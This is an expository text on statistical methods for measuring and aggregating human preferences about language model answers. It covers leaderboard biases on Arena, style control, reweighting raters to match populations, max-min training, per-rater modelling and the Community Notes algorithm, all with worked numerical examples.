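Arena also lets companies test models under code names before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and others, documented private testing and uneven sampling of models on the site. The programmer Simon Willison explained that a company has an unfair advantage if it can submit dozens of versions and publish only the best. He also noted the paper's disclosure that some of its authors had submitted models to the leaderboard.

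With 1,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. So if a company tests ten equally good versions, luck alone will make the best score about 17 points too high on average. On the November leaderboard, 17 extra points would have moved a model from tenth place to third.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. That is true of the part of the bias that comes from luck. If the chosen version collects another 9,000 votes after release, its expected advantage falls from 17 points to less than 2, even if the early votes still count.

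New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from the voters' tastes. Suppose the ten versions are equally accurate but differ in tone and length. The company releases the one that Arena's visitors like best, and later visitors with the same tastes like it too. The score is a fair measure of what these voters prefer, but it has risen without any gain in accuracy. A reward model gets the same advantage when the raters whose choices trained it also supply the held-out choices used to test it.

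Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), allow companies to test several versions of a model before release. A company can withdraw an unreleased model from testing, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it will publish the score. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. Arena also gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. The rules are the same for everyone, but a company with the staff to build ten versions gets more attempts and more data about Arena's voters than a company that can build only one.

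Arena now samples public models at roughly equal rates, except that new and leading models appear more often. It reweights the votes so that frequent appearances don't raise a model's score, but models that appear less often still have less certain scores. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies and others, so it may rank some of its own customers.

### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and others put their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. This can happen even on a site with millions of votes. Suppose the two leading models have each faced the same rivals 5,000 times, and one has won 2,550 times and the other 2,500. The first leads by about 7 rating points. Removing 100 of its wins leaves it with 2,450 out of 4,900, or exactly half, which erases the lead. The site's nine million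 other votes barely affect the gap between these two because they mostly concern other models.

Someone has to pick those 100 votes deliberately, because losing 100 at random would make little difference. The example is more relevant to manipulation, since a motivated group could add votes just as a researcher can remove them. Moondra and colleagues cite two studies of such attacks. Blind voting gives some protection, but a group that can recognise a model's style can still favour it, so Arena relies on its filter for anomalous voters to catch them.

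Arena reports a range of possible ranks beside each model's position to account for ordinary sampling error. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. In the example, each score would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so both models could be first. More votes would narrow the range, but they would not correct for a skewed pool of voters.

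### Adjusting for style

Arena does try to correct for one kind of taste. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a method called style control. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, the formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

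where L is the length of an answer and γ measures how much voters favour longer ones. Dividing by the total length makes 40 words against 20 count for much more than 520 against 500. The full version also includes the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

Suppose γ is 1, and a model that writes 600-word answers beats a rival that writes 300-word answers 55 per cent of the time. Its log-odds of winning are 0.20, and the formula attributes 0.33 to length. Subtracting that leaves −0.13, so the model would be expected to win only 47 per cent of the time if both wrote equally long answers, and it ranks below its rival after this adjustment.

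When Li and colleagues applied the method, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the method to how positive an answer sounds.

Style control gives the right correction only if style is neither part of quality nor correlated with it. If a parent asks about a child's fever, the longer of two answers may win because it lists the symptoms that need a doctor. The formula accounts for the answer's length but not for the usefulness of that list, so it attributes some of the win to length and lowers the score of a model that habitually gives such warnings. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for randomised trials, in which researchers could vary an answer's length while keeping its content fixed.

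The problem could be large because the formula gives each model its own score, so its estimate of the value of length comes mainly from cases where a model writes more or less than usual. The model may also do a better or worse job in those cases. Fradkin and colleagues found that only 9 per cent of the variation in accuracy is between models, and the rest is between answers from the same model.

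The right adjustment also depends on the ranking's purpose. A company that wants to know which model is more often correct should try to remove the effect of neat formatting. But if it wants to know which model people will enjoy using, removing that effect makes the criterion deficient, because clear tables are part of what people enjoy. A single value of γ also describes only the average voter, and the estimates by Fradkin and colleagues suggest that people differ widely in how much they like length and tables.

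In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default on its web search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there. When it began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, and it added a correction for each. The correction for position is easy to defend, since an answer's position has no bearing on its quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time doesn't affect what an answer says, but someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may care about it a good deal.

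## Recruiting and reweighting raters to match a population

Arena's corrections for length and position don't adjust for who its voters are. A developer who knows who the raters are can also make their combined choices resemble those of a target population, either by recruiting a matching mix of people or by giving some people's choices more weight afterwards. Pollsters have long done both, with mixed results.

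### Post-stratification

The simplest kind of reweighting is post-stratification. The developer sorts the raters into groups and gives each rater the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the target population}}{\text{group's share of the rater pool}}$$

For example, 1,000 raters compare a short answer with a long one:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rater pool | 80% | 20% |
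| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Prefer the short answer | 70% | 30% |
| Weight of each rater | 0.5 | 3 |

Without weights, the short answer gets 62 per cent of the choices (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). With weights it gets 46 per cent (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30), so the long answer wins.

Weights have a cost. Each group B rater now counts six times as much as a group A rater, so a few odd choices in group B can move the result. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with an effective sample size:

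$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones.

The developer can use the weights to train a reward model and to test it. In experiments with health surveys, *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026) found that weighting the test data made a larger and more consistent difference than weighting the training data. Rater pools may behave differently, but weighting the test data is still sensible. In the earlier example of a reward model that always sided with the larger group, it would have corrected the model's measured accuracy from 94 to 85 per cent, provided the developer had recorded each rater's group.

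### Copying labels instead of weighting them

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) present Population-Aligned Instance Replication, a method that calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each label until it appears that many times. In the example, doubling the weights gives 1 for group A and 6 for group B, so each A label appears once and each B label appears six times. The resulting 800 labels from A and 1,200 from B match the population's 40–60 split, although only 200 people supplied the 1,200 labels.

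The PAIR experiment used real tweets but simulated raters. The researchers started with 3,000 English tweets, each labelled by 15 people for offensive language and hate speech, and used 12 labels per tweet to estimate how likely people were to object to it. Half the simulated raters were lenient and half were strict. A lenient rater's chance of objecting was between 5 and 30 percentage points below the estimate, and a strict rater's was the same distance above it. A representative dataset had six lenient and six strict labels per tweet. A skewed one had six lenient and three strict, and PAIR repaired it by adding one copy of each strict label.

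Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset and checked its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities matched the share of people who had objected. For offensive language, skewed pools worsened calibration, and the effect grew as the two kinds of rater differed more. PAIR restored calibration to about the level of the representative pool. The F1 score, which measures yes-or-no classification, hardly differed between datasets, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed both the problem and the improvement from PAIR.

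PAIR didn't improve calibration for hate speech, which Eckman and colleagues attribute mainly to the rarity of that label. The benchmark they measured calibration against may also be at fault. If nobody originally objected to a tweet and the bias is 20 points, strict raters object 20 per cent of the time. Lenient raters still never object, because a probability can't fall below zero. The simulated population therefore objects 10 per cent of the time, while the benchmark apparently stays at zero. As a result, a model that learned the population's view perfectly could look worse than one trained on too many lenient raters. This problem can't occur on tweets that 40 to 60 per cent of people had objected to, and there PAIR showed signs of working for hate speech too.

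The simulation is close to a best case for reweighting, since raters differed only by group and the researchers knew everyone's group.

### A test on real preferences

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the choices of 1,394 raters in PRISM. They set quotas for seven traits, including religion and education, to match US adults, then drew a panel of 145 raters with the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. They trained three copies of a Llama model: one on the panel's choices alone, one on everyone's choices with each rater weighted by their chance of being drawn for the panel, and one on everyone's choices without weights.

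GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8 per cent of the time, and the reweighted model did so 52.0 per cent of the time.

Better representation probably doesn't explain most of the panel's advantage. Sana and colleagues prove that reweighting is equivalent to averaging the training objective over every panel the lottery could have drawn, so both methods aim at the same population. But they trained all the models for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the other two went through 57,750 comparisons twice. The panel's model kept its lead when they shortened its training, but it still went through its data more than 12 times. A model trained the same way on a random panel of 145 raters would have helped separate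 the effects of representation and repetition, but the comparison didn't include one.

The reweighted model offers a cleaner test, but its gain was small. That gain may have come partly or wholly from another change, since the reweighted model also stopped giving more weight to people who supplied more comparisons. The panel also matched the US population only loosely. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, so many of the people who filled American quotas lived elsewhere.

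### Borrowing strength across small groups

If a group has only four raters and all of them happen to prefer the short answer, post-stratification treats the whole group as unanimous. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) first estimates each group's preference with help from the other groups, and only then weights the estimates by population share. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) identifies this partial pooling as a difference from traditional weighting. In its simplest form, the estimate for group g is

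$$\hat\theta_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + m}\,\bar y_g + \frac{m}{n_g + m}\,\bar y$$

where $n_g$ is the number of raters in the group, $\bar y_g$ is the share of them who prefer the short answer and $\bar y$ is the average across groups. The number m is small if groups differ a lot and large if they are much alike. With m at 16 and an average of 50 per cent, four unanimous raters give an estimate of 60 per cent, while 400 unanimous raters give 98 per cent. A full model does this with several traits at once, so a small group borrows most from people who resemble it.

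Political scientists have had some success with MRP. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) used it on a survey of Xbox players before the 2012 US presidential election. The players didn't resemble the electorate, but after the researchers divided voters into 6,528 groups and applied MRP, their estimates came close to those of telephone polls. But one of the researchers acknowledged in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) that standard errors from such volunteers "do not have a clear statistical interpretation".

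Petrova and colleagues took a similar approach in HUMAINE, where the adjustments for voters' age, ethnicity and politics stay near zero unless the votes support larger ones. Because the adjustments are added together, they can't represent a taste specific to a combination of groups, such as one that only young conservatives have.

Partial pooling also hides real differences. If the group of four does come from a nearly unanimous population, an estimate of 60 per cent is badly wrong.

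### What weighting cannot repair

Post-stratification can't give weight to a group with no raters, because the formula would divide by zero. If nobody from group B had joined the pool, the short answer would have 70 per cent support whatever the weights. MRP can estimate an absent group's views, but only by assuming that its members resemble people who did take part. Online pools always miss some people. In 2018 the Pew Research Center estimated that more than 10 per cent of Americans didn't use the internet, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers only English speakers.

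The few members of a group who join may also be unrepresentative of it. Suppose the group B raters in the pool choose the short answer 80 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of group B as a whole prefer it. The raw result is then 72 per cent and the weighted result 76 per cent, while the truth is still 46 per cent. Weighting increases the error because it gives more influence to these unrepresentative raters. This may partly explain the results of a Pew study of nine volunteer panels, quoted by YouGov, a polling company with its own online panel. Most of the panels used quotas or similar methods to look representative, yet Pew found "widespread errors" in their estimates for Black and Hispanic people.

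Traits that nobody recorded remain uncorrected. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans whose organisers had matched them to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Before further weighting, the survey still underestimated Donald Trump's 2024 vote, with a typical error of 12 percentage points per state even among confirmed voters. Chooi analyses such errors with an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

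$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and giving a certain answer, f is the fraction of the population that takes part, and σ is the spread of answers in the population. When f is tiny, even a very weak correlation causes a large error in the estimate. Among all respondents, ρ averaged only −0.0044 for Trump voters, but the survey's 4,222 Texans gave an estimate of his vote about as accurate as one from 19 randomly chosen people.

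By the same reasoning, the 1,000 raters in the example are about as accurate before weighting as 10 randomly chosen people, because a random sample of 10 would typically be off by 16 points too. Kish's figure of 500 after weighting accounts only for the uneven weights. It holds if the raters in each group choose as the rest of that group would.

Chooi cut the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5 by assuming that the bias would be the same as in 2016. Pollsters can estimate that bias because they eventually learn the election result, but developers rarely get an equivalent for people's preferences between chatbot answers.

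A biased pool of raters may still be useful for measuring change. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) calculated that a Facebook survey of 250,000 people a week estimated the US vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would. *Big data, big problems* (2021) replied that no single number sums up a survey's usefulness and that this survey was meant to detect trends. If a pool's bias stays constant, it largely cancels out when a developer compares one month's ratings with the next.

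Weighting also does little to correct an estimate if the recorded traits are only weakly related to the ratings. If 55 per cent of both groups preferred the short answer, weighting wouldn't change the estimate, but it would raise the standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points. And if people join the pool mainly because they are enthusiastic about technology, weighting by age or gender reduces the enthusiasts' influence only as far as enthusiasm varies with those traits. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy's 2018 report for the Pew Research Center, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, cites two studies in which demographic weighting often barely reduced the bias of volunteer samples and sometimes increased it.

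It is therefore discouraging that Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics hardly predict a new rater's choices, though a modest difference between groups can still shift an average. Attitudes might work better, but to calculate the weights, a developer needs to know how common each attitude is in the population. No census records this for concern for protecting vulnerable people, the only trait that reliably mattered by itself in Maurer and colleagues' split-half test.

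Adding more traits creates another problem, because the number of combinations of traits grows much faster than the number of raters. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, considered eight traits for an election poll of 2,062 people. These produced 12,347 combinations, and those with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

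The usual way round this is raking, which adjusts the weights until each trait matches the population separately. It can miss a skew in how the traits combine:

| | Share of population | Share of pool | Prefer the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Young non-graduates | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Older graduates | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Older non-graduates | 25% | 40% | 60% |

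Half the pool is young and half are graduates, as in the population, so raking, which matches each trait separately, changes nothing. Yet 54 per cent of the pool prefers the short answer, while 45 per cent of the population would. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a compromise that matches each trait exactly and combinations of traits approximately.

### Recruiting the right mix

A developer who recruits 400 people from group A and 600 from group B doesn't need weights, and the result has half the variance of the reweighted pool of 800 and 200. So 500 raters recruited in the same proportions would be as precise as the original 1,000. If raters from group A cost $10 each and those from group B $30, the 500 would cost $11,000 and the original pool $14,000. Recruiting the 500 remains cheaper until group B raters cost six times as much as group A raters.

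Reweighting existing labels takes almost no extra work. Discarding surplus raters is even simpler but wastes data. Zhang and colleagues offer balanced subsets of Community Alignment. In one of them, the share of men among Indian raters falls from 69 to 54 per cent. In the example, a balanced subset would keep all 200 raters from group B but only 133 from group A, and the variance would be about 50 per cent higher than with weights.

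Developers can also recruit more raters from the groups where they expect the most error. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) spends a limited budget for human ratings on the groups whose views a language model predicts worst. It treats gender, age and education separately, so it could overlook a problem specific to older women.

Samples recruited by quota usually still need weighting. PRISM found some skew even in its census-matched samples and partly corrected it afterwards. Quotas also don't help if the people who accept the work are unusual for their group, as the survey of Trump voters showed.

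### Which population?

So far the target population has been a given. But suppose group B makes up 60 per cent of a country's citizens and only 30 per cent of the chatbot's users. The same ratings then produce different winners:

| Target population | Group A | Group B | Prefer the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 40% | 60% | 46% |
| Users | 70% | 30% | 58% |

Both calculations are correct, and more data would only make each result more precise. The short answer wins whenever group A makes up more than half of the target population.

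A company can reasonably match raters to its own users, since they read the answers. Kraus and Kroll (2025) did this in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* to choose between two filters for a workplace chatbot. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter would block and asked 80 people whether each one called for an opinion or a value judgement. They recruited people with a degree and fluent English from six countries, to resemble the chatbot's users. The raters mostly said yes, so Kraus and Kroll favoured the stricter filter. The same recruitment rules would be hard to defend for a public service. Matching raters to current users also leaves out people who stopped using a chatbot because they disliked its answers.

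Citizens are the natural target population if raters exercise authority on behalf of a public. Coyne thinks this role is most defensible on contested political questions. For other questions, the people affected may matter more. In the college admissions example, most customers came from high-income families, so weighting the raters to match the customers would preserve the bias against mentioning the Pell Grant. To judge whether a dose is safe, the developer needs experts, whatever their demographic mix.

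When a dataset covers several countries, someone must also decide how much each country counts. India has about two thirds of the combined population of the five countries in Community Alignment. Weighting the countries by population would let Indian preferences dominate a shared model, but weighting them equally would give an Italian many times the weight of an Indian.

After choosing a population, a developer still has to decide whether to aim for the best average or to protect those who would do worst. The PRISM study simulated this choice by having random groups of 100 Americans pick one language model for everybody. All-white groups tended to pick models with higher average ratings across the whole US sample than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) therefore asks developers to state their priorities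 between groups before dividing a budget for human feedback.

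## Modelling raters separately instead of averaging them

Reweighting changes how much each rater counts, but it still merges all their choices into one score per answer. A developer can instead keep a record of their disagreements. The simplest methods record only how the raters split. Others fit a score for each group of raters or a couple of numbers for each rater, and the most detailed predict how each rater would judge an answer none of them has seen.

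### Judges that report a split

An ordinary LLM judge names a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state what share of people would prefer each answer. If several raters have labelled a pair, the judge can learn to state their average. If only one has, the judge earns a reward based on a scoring rule called the Brier score:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

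Here p is the judge's predicted probability that a person prefers answer B, and y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if not. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer B. A judge that predicts 100 per cent scores 1 when the rater chooses B and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.70. A judge that predicts 70 per cent scores 0.91 when the rater chooses B and 0.51 otherwise, for an average of 0.79, the highest possible. Over many pairs, the judge can therefore learn to predict the split from only one vote per pair.

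Li and colleagues define the target as the chance that a randomly chosen member of the population prefers B. The average label is an unbiased estimate of that chance only if the raters are drawn at random from the population. In the earlier example, 62 per cent of the pool preferred the short answer but only 46 per cent of the population did. A perfectly trained judge would predict 62 per cent, and new labels from the same pool would agree with it.

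Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, supplied the labels for training and for the main test in place of human raters. A small Google model's best mean squared error from prompting alone, with step-by-step reasoning, was 0.107. Training on single labels cut this to 0.076, but a standard rescaling of the untrained model's probabilities reached 0.084 with much less work. The results show that a judge can learn a distribution of opinion, but this distribution came from a language model, and persona prompts had produced stereotypes in the earlier tests of LLM judges.

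### Lotteries over models

A leaderboard can also use the splits without forcing them into one score per model. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, illustrate this with three models and two groups of voters:

| Contest | First model's share among English speakers | First model's share among Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
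| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

English speakers have a clear favourite, but Spanish speakers' votes form a cycle in which model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. If each pair were compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the Spanish votes would give all three models the same score and predict an even vote in contests that split 80 to 20.

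A maximal lottery picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, no rival wins more than half of the votes against the model picked. For Spanish speakers, each model has a one-in-three chance. Against model 1, the lottery wins 50 per cent of votes when it picks model 1, 20 per cent when it picks model 2 and 80 per cent when it picks model 3, for an average of 50 per cent. For English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1.

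The result can depend heavily on who votes. If 49 per cent of the voters in this example speak English, the lottery gives models 1 and 3 a chance of about 49.5 per cent each. If 51 per cent do, model 1 beats both rivals and the lottery always picks it. The change hardly matters in the combined vote, where models 1 and 3 are almost tied, but Spanish speakers would now always get a model that loses to model 3 four times out of five.

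Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the lowest win rate over a range of possible mixes of voters. If the mix could be anything from all English speakers to all Spanish speakers, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. It wins at least 40 per cent of the votes in each group against any rival. Always picking model 1 would guarantee 50 per cent of the votes among English speakers but only 20 per cent among Spanish speakers.

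On votes from LMArena, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over four models. In held-out votes, making the lottery more robust raised the win rate in the worst-served language groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The LMArena data identify voters only by the language of their prompts, so some of these differences may again reflect how well a model writes a language rather than voters' tastes. A bias that groups share is harder to correct. If English and Spanish speakers both reward a confident tone, the confident model wins in both groups and therefore in both kinds of lottery.

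### Training for the worst-off group

Max-min training applies a similar idea to a language model. A 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues fits one reward model to each group's choices, then trains the language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]$$

Here u is a group, r_u is its reward model and π is the language model being trained. The full version also includes the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

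Suppose answer A is worth 3 to 90 per cent of raters and 0 to the other 10 per cent, while answer B is worth 1 to everybody. Training on average reward would favour A, which averages 2.7 against B's 1. Max-min training would favour B, because the worst-off group gets 1 from B and 0 from A.

In *SharedRep-RLHF* (AAAI 2026), Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz tested what happens when the worst-off group also supplies few labels. They repeated a small experiment on film reviews in which a constructed majority preferred positive reviews and a constructed minority preferred concise ones. The minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With a smaller share, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate, so the training protected preferences that differed slightly from its actual ones.

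The 20 per cent figure shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. In the theory that Mukherjee and colleagues use, the possible error of a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, whatever its share of the total, and a group that supplies 1 per cent of a million comparisons still supplies 10,000. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, needs less data from small groups because it learns a common set of features from all raters and fits only the weights on those features separately for each group. It improved win rates by up to 20 per cent over the original method. Both methods require each rater's group to be known or inferred by clustering.

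Max-min training also has a problem that more data can't solve. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a group's scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to all the minority's scores in the example would leave the predicted choices unchanged. But max-min training would switch to A, because A would then be worth 3 to the majority and 5 to the minority, while B would be worth 1 and 6. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and remove it by restricting the form of the reward function. This restriction makes the calculation definite, but it doesn't establish that a score of 1 means the same benefit to both groups.

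### An offset and a slope for each rater

Groups are a crude way to describe raters, many of whom differ mainly in how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, keeps two numbers for each person. If r is a reward model's score for an answer, rater j's rating s is

$$s = \alpha_j r + \beta_j + \text{noise}$$

The offset β_j is high for generous raters, and the slope α_j is high for those who spread their ratings widely. Someone with only a few ratings could look generous by luck, so PEBS shrinks each estimate towards the average, as MRP does for small groups. Suppose the noise in a single rating has 2.5 times the variance of the raters' true offsets. If a rater's offset looks 15 points above average after five ratings, PEBS estimates it as 10 points above. After 50 ratings, the estimate would be about 14 points above.

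Raj tested this on ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, who scored answers from 0 to 100. Using one offset and slope for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points in predicting a held-out rating. PEBS cut it to 23.3, a reduction of 8.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5 per cent. PEBS began to help at about five ratings per rater, while separate estimates without shrinkage needed about 20. Demographic groups couldn't replace the individual estimates, since only gender, of six traits, was reliably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

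PEBS doesn't change the prediction of which of two answers a rater will prefer, because applying a positive slope and an offset keeps the scores in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3 per cent with and without it. The offset also cancels out when the same rater compares two answers, so most of the improvement is irrelevant to a reward model trained on comparisons. PEBS is more useful when a developer pools scores from different people, because an answer that got 60 from a harsh rater may be better than one that got 70 from a generous rater.

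But PEBS measures harshness against the reward model, which can itself be biased. If the reward model overrates confident answers, a careful rater who saw many of them will give lower scores than the model predicts. PEBS will record her as harsh, and a developer who corrects for this will raise scores that were right. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28 per cent of raters. Shrinkage pulls estimates toward the average, most strongly for people with few ratings, so if members of an underrepresented group each supply fewer ratings, the estimates for its unusual members will be distorted most. Raj recommends a separate audit for such raters when their views matter to a decision.

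### Taking viewpoint out of a rating

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, also keeps two numbers for each rater but uses them to look for agreement across political divides. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict the rating that user u gives note n as

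$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept i_u is the rater's leniency. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative otherwise. The remaining term, the note intercept i_n, estimates how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint. The system originally published a note if its intercept reached 0.40, and that is still the main threshold.

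The system infers who is on the left or right from who rates alike, without being given political labels, by finding the values that best predict all the ratings together. It penalises large intercepts more than large viewpoint factors, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

The table shows two notes, with that penalty left out. Left-leaning raters are at −1, right-leaning raters are at +1, and the constant and leniency add up to 0.4 for every rater.

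| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Note's viewpoint factor | Note intercept | Plain average if 90% of raters lean left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Broadly liked note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

A plain average would rank the partisan note first because most of the raters lean left. The intercepts put the broadly liked note well ahead, and they would stay the same if 90 per cent of the raters leaned right. The formula therefore corrects for a skewed pool without census data or any record of the raters' backgrounds, as long as some raters from each side have judged the note.

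The formula does not remove a bias that both sides share. Suppose all raters add 0.2 to their rating when a note sounds authoritative. A plain note might then get 0.6 from both the left and the right, while an authoritative note with the same content gets 0.8 from both. Viewpoint explains none of the difference, so the formula attributes it to the note. The plain version gets an intercept of 0.2 and stays hidden, while the authoritative version gets 0.4 and appears under the post.

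The same thing happens if raters share the taste to different degrees. Let q_n be the note's real helpfulness, B_n how authoritative it sounds, and g + d_u the weight that rater u gives to that, where g is the average weight and d_u is this rater's departure from it. The rating contains

$$q_n + (g + d_u)B_n = (q_n + gB_n) + d_u B_n$$

The last term differs between raters, so a viewpoint factor can absorb it if it lines up with the axis. The bracketed part is the same for every rater, so it goes into the note intercept, and collecting more ratings would not separate q_n from gB_n, however many were added.

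There is still evidence that the intercept captures something useful. Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter showed a sample of its users misleading tweets with or without a note. Users who saw notes picked by the formula were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet than those who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes picked by a simple supermajority of raters. In a later survey, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the formula's notes helpful, so raters' agreement across the divide didn't fully carry over to other users.

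The formula can also represent only as many kinds of disagreement as it has viewpoint axes. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million ratings with a second axis, which improved its predictions of unseen ratings. They interpret the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were neutral on the second axis but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Their intercepts were low with one axis and with two, so adding the second axis would not by itself get them published, though it would show that people at one end of that axis had found them helpful.

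Notes with few ratings face a separate disadvantage. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the penalty on intercepts has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so a note whose intercept would eventually settle at 0.5 needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Li and Bakker (2026) observed this effect in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, where a language model wrote notes on X. Raters liked its notes better than human ones on average, but X published only 13 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of human notes, at least partly because the model's notes tended to arrive later and had collected fewer ratings.

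The most direct contamination comes from filtering raters by their agreement with a standard they helped to set. In the 2022 version, the system first labelled notes as helpful or unhelpful using everyone's ratings. It then dropped raters who had matched fewer than 66 per cent of those labels and refitted the formula.

Such a rule may also change how people rate. In September 2022 the platform began to make the right to write notes depend on how well a person's ratings agreed with the final verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint axis then fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk bought Twitter the following month, so the rule may not be the only cause.

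Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they agree with the majority. A rater who always dislikes one side's notes would keep her influence, because the formula can predict her ratings from her viewpoint. But a rater who is immune to a bias that everyone else shares might lose influence, because the formula would predict that she likes authoritative notes as others do, and her ratings would look erratic each time she didn't. Their method predicts new ratings better than the platform's does, but those ratings also contain the shared bias.

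### Juries of predicted raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) went further and predicted each rater's verdict on comments that nobody in the training data had seen. The data comprised 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model combines representations of the comment's text, the rater's demographic groups and the individual rater, so it can use information from similar people while still learning how someone differs from them.

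The user then chooses a jury, for instance six women and six men, or twelve people with a particular mix of ethnicities and politics. The system draws 100 matching juries, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's verdict. It can also show how much the verdict depends on the jury's make-up by finding the smallest change that would reverse it.

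Predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one prediction per comment. A version given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about the individual. Orlikowski and colleagues similarly found that rater ID numbers predict ratings better than demographic traits do. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

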